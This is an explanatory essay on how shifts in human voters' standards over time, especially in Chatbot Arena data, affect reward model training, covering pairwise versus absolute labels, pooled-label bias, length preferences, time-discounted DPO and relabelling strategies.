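*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward model training as logistic regression on differences in reward. Arena fits its scores in much the same way, but it estimates one strength for each model, while a reward model calculates a reward from the text of each answer.

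If voters value two answers to the same prompt at 2 and 1, then become stricter and lower both values by 0.8, the new values are 1.2 and 0.2. The difference is still 1, so the votes come out as before and training produces the same reward model. The change cancels within each pair even if its size varies between prompts, for example if voters become much stricter about code and no stricter about poems.

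For the same reason, rewards, like Arena scores, have no natural zero, so a developer can't tell from a reward of 1.2 whether people would find the answer acceptable.

Stricter voters can still affect which pairs end up in the training data. A "both are bad" vote doesn't identify a preferred answer, so this loss can't use it. As voters reject both answers more often, a reward model gets fewer examples of a bad answer beating a worse one. That could matter early in the main model's training, when it still writes many bad answers.

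### Labels that depend on the standard

*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) lists two other common kinds of feedback, numerical ratings and yes-or-no labels such as thumbs up or down. Both are absolute verdicts. If an answer has quality q and the voter's acceptance threshold is s, a simple model of a thumbs up is

P(thumbs up) = σ(q − s)

An answer one unit above the threshold gets a thumbs up 73% of the time. If the threshold rises by one unit, that rate falls to 50%, and no other term in the formula offsets the change.

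Numerical ratings have the same weakness. An older example is the reward model in the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), which NVIDIA trained on about 10,000 human-labelled examples. The model predicted values for several attributes of an answer, and the reward was a weighted sum of these values. If raters had become stricter halfway through the labelling, their lower ratings would have directly affected the reward.

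If every reward falls by the same amount, the drop does little harm by itself, because the best answer still scores highest and reinforcement learning pushes the main model in the same direction. It causes problems when a developer uses a fixed reward cut-off or combines labels from periods with different standards.

A developer might use "both are bad" votes as such a cut-off, discarding every conversation in which the voter rejected both answers. In the fourteen frozen pairs that Chen and colleagues compared directly, this filter would have kept 84.5% of the battles from 2023 and 76.7% of those from 2024. The later part of the training set would be smaller and would probably contain fewer of the prompts that were hard for the models.

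### How pooled labels can undervalue newer answers

Combining labels from several periods can even make better answers look worse. In an invented example, an older model's answers have a quality of 1 and a newer model's have 1.5. The acceptance threshold is 0 in a lenient year and 1 in a strict year.

| | Accepted in the lenient year | Accepted in the strict year |
|---|---|---|
| Older model's answers | 73% | 50% |
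| Newer model's answers | 82% | 62% |

Voters in either year would accept the newer answers more often than the older ones. But if people labelled the older answers only in the lenient year and the newer ones only in the strict year, the dataset would show acceptance rates of 73% for the older answers and 62% for the newer ones. A reward model trained on these labels would score the older answers at 1 and the newer ones at 0.5. It would predict that people prefer an older answer to a newer one 62% of the time, when they actually prefer the newer one that often. A filter that keeps answers with an acceptance rate of at least 70% would keep the older answers and discard the newer ones.

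The reward model's input doesn't include which company's model wrote an answer, so it would attribute the difference in votes between older and newer answers to something in the text. In Caoui's Arena data, the average answer was almost twice as long in 2025 as in 2024. A reward model trained on pooled labels could therefore learn to score long answers lower, and the main model would learn to write short ones, although no voter had objected to the length. If the older and newer answers looked alike, the reward model would give both an intermediate score.

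Adding the year as a variable doesn't solve the problem. Let δ be the rise in the threshold between the two years. The labels show that the older answers are worth 1 and the newer ones 0.5 + δ, so the newer answers are worth 0.5 if δ is 0 and 1.5 if δ is 1. Every value of δ fits the labels equally well, and more labels of the same kind wouldn't narrow it down.

Having people label some of the older answers again in the strict year would help. If acceptance of those answers has fallen from 73% to 50%, δ must be 1, and the newer answers are worth 1.5. With 1,000 labels on the older answers in each year, the margin of error on δ would be about ±0.19. Alternatively, voters could compare older and newer answers side by side. If the newer ones win 62% of the time, they are worth 0.5 more, which again gives a δ of 1.

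A developer needs only a sample of answers labeled in both years. It could also use fresh answers from an unchanged model, as re-anchoring does, if the prompts are comparable.

Developers can also avoid mixing standards by turning ratings made close together into comparisons. In *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), people give numerical feedback to a learning agent while it performs a task, and their criteria shift as they watch. The method compares ratings only within a five-second window, which covers ten ratings, because it assumes that a person's standard stays roughly constant for that long. It treats two ratings as equal if they differ by less than 5% of the full range. Raters of chatbot answers work much more slowly, so the window would have to be longer, perhaps a single sitting.

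### What pairwise votes still carry from their period

Pairwise votes protect a reward model from changes that affect both answers equally, but people can also change their minds about which answer is better. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) asked the same people to make moral choices in several sessions. For each participant, it trained a model on the choices from one session and tested it on later ones. Random answering would make a person about equally hard to predict in every later session, so errors that grow over time suggest that the person's views are drifting. Errors grew in three of the four settings tested this way. Because the models learned from pairwise choices, this drift was in the preferences themselves.

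Voters' taste in length and formatting could drift this way on Arena. Arena's style control estimates separate coefficients for style, but an ordinary reward model learns voters' taste for long answers as part of quality. In a 2025 post, LMArena plotted its style coefficients over time and called them "fairly stable". It is unclear from the post whether each point on the graph uses only votes from that time or all votes up to then. Using all the votes would smooth out any change.

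The much smaller *RSI Arena* had less stable results. Its coefficient for length rose from 0.17 in the first stage of voting to 0.39 in the second. If the unit is a typical difference in length, the longer of two equally good answers would win 54% of the time in the first stage and 60% in the second. Bold text helped in the first stage but made no difference in the second. Chance may explain part of these changes because there were few votes.

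A small preference for length shifts a leaderboard score by a few points, but it can have a large effect in training. Reinforcement learning keeps pushing the main model towards whatever earns more reward, so answers can grow far longer than any voter wanted.

The mix of prompts matters less for a reward model than for a leaderboard, because a reward model scores each answer to a particular prompt. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) similarly ranks models by prompt. It trains a language model on Arena votes to produce a separate set of Bradley–Terry strengths for each prompt, so two models can have one gap on easy prompts and another on hard ones. If users then submit more hard prompts, neither gap has to change.

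The mix of prompts determines what the reward model is trained on. In the votes that LMArena collected with its new interface in 2025, 37% of prompts counted as hard and 26% involved coding, compared with 12% for creative writing and 7% for mathematics. A developer whose customers mostly write fiction would rely on a small part of the data.

The public votes also include few comparisons for most pairs of models, and none involving recent models. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (September 2026) describes the votes from April to July 2025 as the latest public release. These 135,634 votes cover 53 models, an average of about 98 per possible pair, and the researchers kept only 16 models so that every pair had some minimum coverage. A reward model trained on these votes can score an answer from a 2026 model because it needs only the text, but the votes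 include no comparisons with such answers.

More battles between old and new models would connect the two generations' ratings, but they might not teach a reward model much. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that if the losing answers are all obviously bad, the reward model may learn about format and refusals but little about subtle questions of truth. Close battles between current models are probably more useful for teaching it about those questions.

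Some developers may also want to use Arena's published scores to correct a reward model. *CHARM* (2025) compared five reward models' scores for various language models' answers with those language models' Arena scores, and found that reward models overrate the answers of certain models. It proposes using the Arena scores to calibrate reward models. A shift in Arena's zero point wouldn't affect a calibration that uses only the gaps between scores. But if one of the language models has been retired and its gap to the others is out of date, the calibration would copy that error into the reward model.

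### What happened when researchers trained on Arena data

The clearest experiment on the value of Arena data comes from Singh and colleagues, although they trained a chatbot directly instead of a reward model. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model three times with the same settings, using samples from Arena battles for 0%, 30% and 70% of the training data. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instruction-following, mathematics, coding and multilingual examples.

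They tested the three versions on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult English prompts from Arena. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each version's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, and most of the gain came with the first 30%. Each win rate is based on 500 prompts and has a margin of error of roughly 4 points, so chance can't explain the overall rise. MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, showed no matching gain. Singh and colleagues conclude that training on Arena data improves a model on Arena-style prompts but not in general.

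Arena objected that this doesn't show what would happen on its leaderboard, because ArenaHard has a fixed set of prompts, an AI judge and no human votes. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings correlate at 98.6% with Arena's. But a test that ranks existing models almost as people do can still exaggerate the progress of a model trained on similar prompts. The training might have taught the model a style that the judge, GPT-4o, rates more highly than people do. The experiment is good evidence that Arena data can greatly improve ArenaHard results, but weak evidence about how many points a model would gain with human voters.

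The experiment also doesn't test drift, because it doesn't compare data from different periods. But Singh and colleagues do have some evidence that recent prompts are especially useful. They examined 197,217 single-turn conversations that Arena sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates within each month cut the number of prompts by about 20% on average, and 7.3% of the prompts from December appeared again word for word in January. A developer with last month's prompts has therefore already seen a few of this month's. Outsiders benefit less, because Arena removes duplicates from its public data and releases that data later.

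### Reward models trained on the released votes

NVIDIA trained a reward model for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) on a commercially usable subset of the 2025 votes, the separate preference dataset HelpSteer3, and synthetic safety examples. The reward model is generative, meaning it writes an assessment before giving a verdict. NVIDIA trained it with reinforcement learning instead of the pairwise loss. As long as such a model learns only from which answer won, a shared change in voters' standards should still have no effect.

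*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same recipe. Its reward model evaluates the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, scores each for helpfulness, and then ranks them. The ranking is relative, but the scores are absolute, so they could drift if they were based on human ratings from several periods. During training, the reward model compares every pair of the main model's answers to the same prompt. With 16 answers per prompt, the number used in *Nemotron 3 Nano*, this would take 120 comparisons.

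Both projects also adjust the reward for length and give a bonus to short answers if their quality is high enough. They did this to save compute, but the adjustment also limits how much of the voters' taste for length the main model can pick up. A developer can correct an outdated taste this way without collecting new votes, if it knows which taste is outdated.

NVIDIA tested its reward model on two public benchmarks and an internal set of examples, and the results improved during training. These tests don't show whether a reward model trained on one year's votes can predict the next year's. A contest run by WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining, came closer to testing this. From November 2024 to February 2025, competitors built models to predict Arena votes in many languages. The announcement compares these models to reward models, but doesn't mention testing them on votes from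 a later period.

No published study seems to have run that test with Arena votes, though it would be fairly simple with the public data. Researchers could train one reward model on votes from 2024 and another on equally many votes from 2025, then test both on unseen votes from each year. If each model did best on votes from its own year, that would show that the votes had changed. To find out whether the cause was the voters' taste or the chatbots' answers, researchers would need new votes on some of the 2024 answers.

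Recommendation systems show how quickly predictions of people's choices can become outdated. *Efficient Dataset Selection for Continual Adaptation of Generative Recommenders* (2026) trained a system on all user activity from before 2022 and tested it on later activity. One measure of accuracy had fallen by 3% after a week and 8% after a month. A reward model should lose accuracy more slowly, because a recommender must also handle new products and passing interests, while much of what makes an answer good stays the same.

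### Giving old votes less weight

If preferences change, a developer can train mostly on recent votes. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the main model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The reward in DPO is implicit and depends on how much more likely the trained model is to write an answer than the starting model was.

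Their version, NS-DPO, multiplies the loss for each pair by

weight = γ^(T − t − 1)

where t is the time of the vote, T is the present and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.95, a vote loses half its weight about every 14 time steps, and one that is 50 steps older than the newest counts for only 8% as much. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

Son and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on several datasets with simulated changes in preferences. In one, answers to survey questions shifted gradually from those typical of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. Ordinary DPO predicted the final preferences correctly about 55% of the time, and the discounted version more than 60%. In another, one reward model chose the preferred answers up to a certain date and a different one chose them afterwards. When the switch came late and the two reward models disagreed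 on most pairs, the gap in accuracy between ordinary and discounted DPO was as much as 20%. Without drift, the two methods did equally well.

They also tried adding the time to each prompt so that the model could learn how preferences depended on it, but this made no meaningful difference. In a smaller synthetic test, a sliding window that ignored all votes before a certain date eventually did about as well as discounting, but needed more training steps.

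These results are encouraging, but the simulated changes were much larger than any in Arena's decisive votes. In the test with two reward models, discounting made little difference when the models disagreed on at most 70% of the pairs. On Arena in 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes changed by at most about 2 percentage points. Discounting those votes would probably lose more information than it gained, although it might help over several years.

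A developer would also have to choose γ without knowing how fast preferences are changing. In one experiment, Son and colleagues calculated γ from the date of the switch in preferences, which they knew because they had created the switch themselves. Their mathematical guarantee similarly requires a known limit on the total change in preferences. Because it allows for drift, halving the guaranteed error takes up to 16 times as much data, compared with 4 times under the usual guarantees for fixed preferences.

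Discounting also wouldn't fix the pooled labels in the earlier example. If all the labels on the older answers come from the lenient year, a reward model that can distinguish older answers from newer ones will still score the older ones at 1, however little weight those labels have, because the data contain no other evidence about those answers. Son and colleagues avoided this problem in their tests with switching reward models by randomly assigning examples to dates, so that each period contained the same kinds of answers, whereas old votes on Arena are mostly about old models.

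*PEARL* (2026) tested a method that selectively discards outdated preferences when only some users change theirs. In one simulation, 75% of users changed their preferences over the first three of ten rounds. The method used some of those early rounds to explore what users now wanted, and by the end it was 3.6 points ahead of a "greedy" alternative. The paper left out preferences that keep changing at a constant rate as unrealistic. That may be right for tastes, but rejections of unchanged models on Arena rose for most of 15 months with no sign of levelling off.

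### Collecting new judgments

A more direct remedy is to keep asking people. Son and colleagues used a fixed dataset, but they point to a large body of research on online training, in which a person or a stronger AI model judges new answers during training. The labels then reflect current preferences and cover the kind of answers the main model now writes. If an AI model is the judge, however, its preferences may be as old as its training data.

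Repeating some old comparisons would show whether a complete relabelling is worth the cost. People often disagree about which answer is better, so a different verdict a year later isn't evidence of drift by itself. The developer also needs to know how often two people agree within the same month. If they agree on 70% of answer pairs, and people voting a year apart agree on 66%, the 4-point drop suggests a change in taste. If each rate is measured on 2,000 pairs, the margin of error on that drop would be about 3 points.

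*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes a way to adapt a reward model without retraining it. The model is given some recent choices as examples, along with how long people took to make them, and adjusts its predictions accordingly. A quick choice suggests a strong preference and a slow one suggests a close call. In simulations, choices alone were enough for people similar to those in the training data, but accuracy fell sharply for people with unfamiliar preferences. Adding response times largely prevented that fall. The main fields in LMArena's 2025 release don't include response times, so outside developers couldn't easily use this method with Arena votes. Discounting older votes would be easier because, as Moondra and colleagues note, each vote comes with the time it was cast.

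### Which standard should a model learn?

These methods assume that recent preferences are the right target. Son and colleagues explicitly treat present preferences as the most important, while accepting that people will use the finished model later, when their preferences may have changed again. An assistant exists to help the people who use it now. If they have learned to expect working code and real sources, a reward model that gives high scores to answers without them will train a worse assistant.

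A fixed standard also has advantages because, as on a leaderboard, it lets a developer compare this year's model with last year's. Newer preferences also aren't always better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that people may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong. If voters came to like confident answers more, a reward model that followed that change would make the main model less reliable.

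Chen and colleagues think the effect of combining labels from several periods depends on what the labels are for. The mix may help a model keep up with what users want, or it may add noise to a target meant to stay fixed. The difference matters most for filters and cut-offs, which need a definite standard. A developer could train on recent comparisons, where a rise in standards that affects both answers equally cancels out, and correct any older acceptability labels by re-anchoring them before applying a cut-off. On matters of taste, such as answer length, the developer would still have to decide whether to follow Arena's voters, who may not want the same things as the developer's customers.
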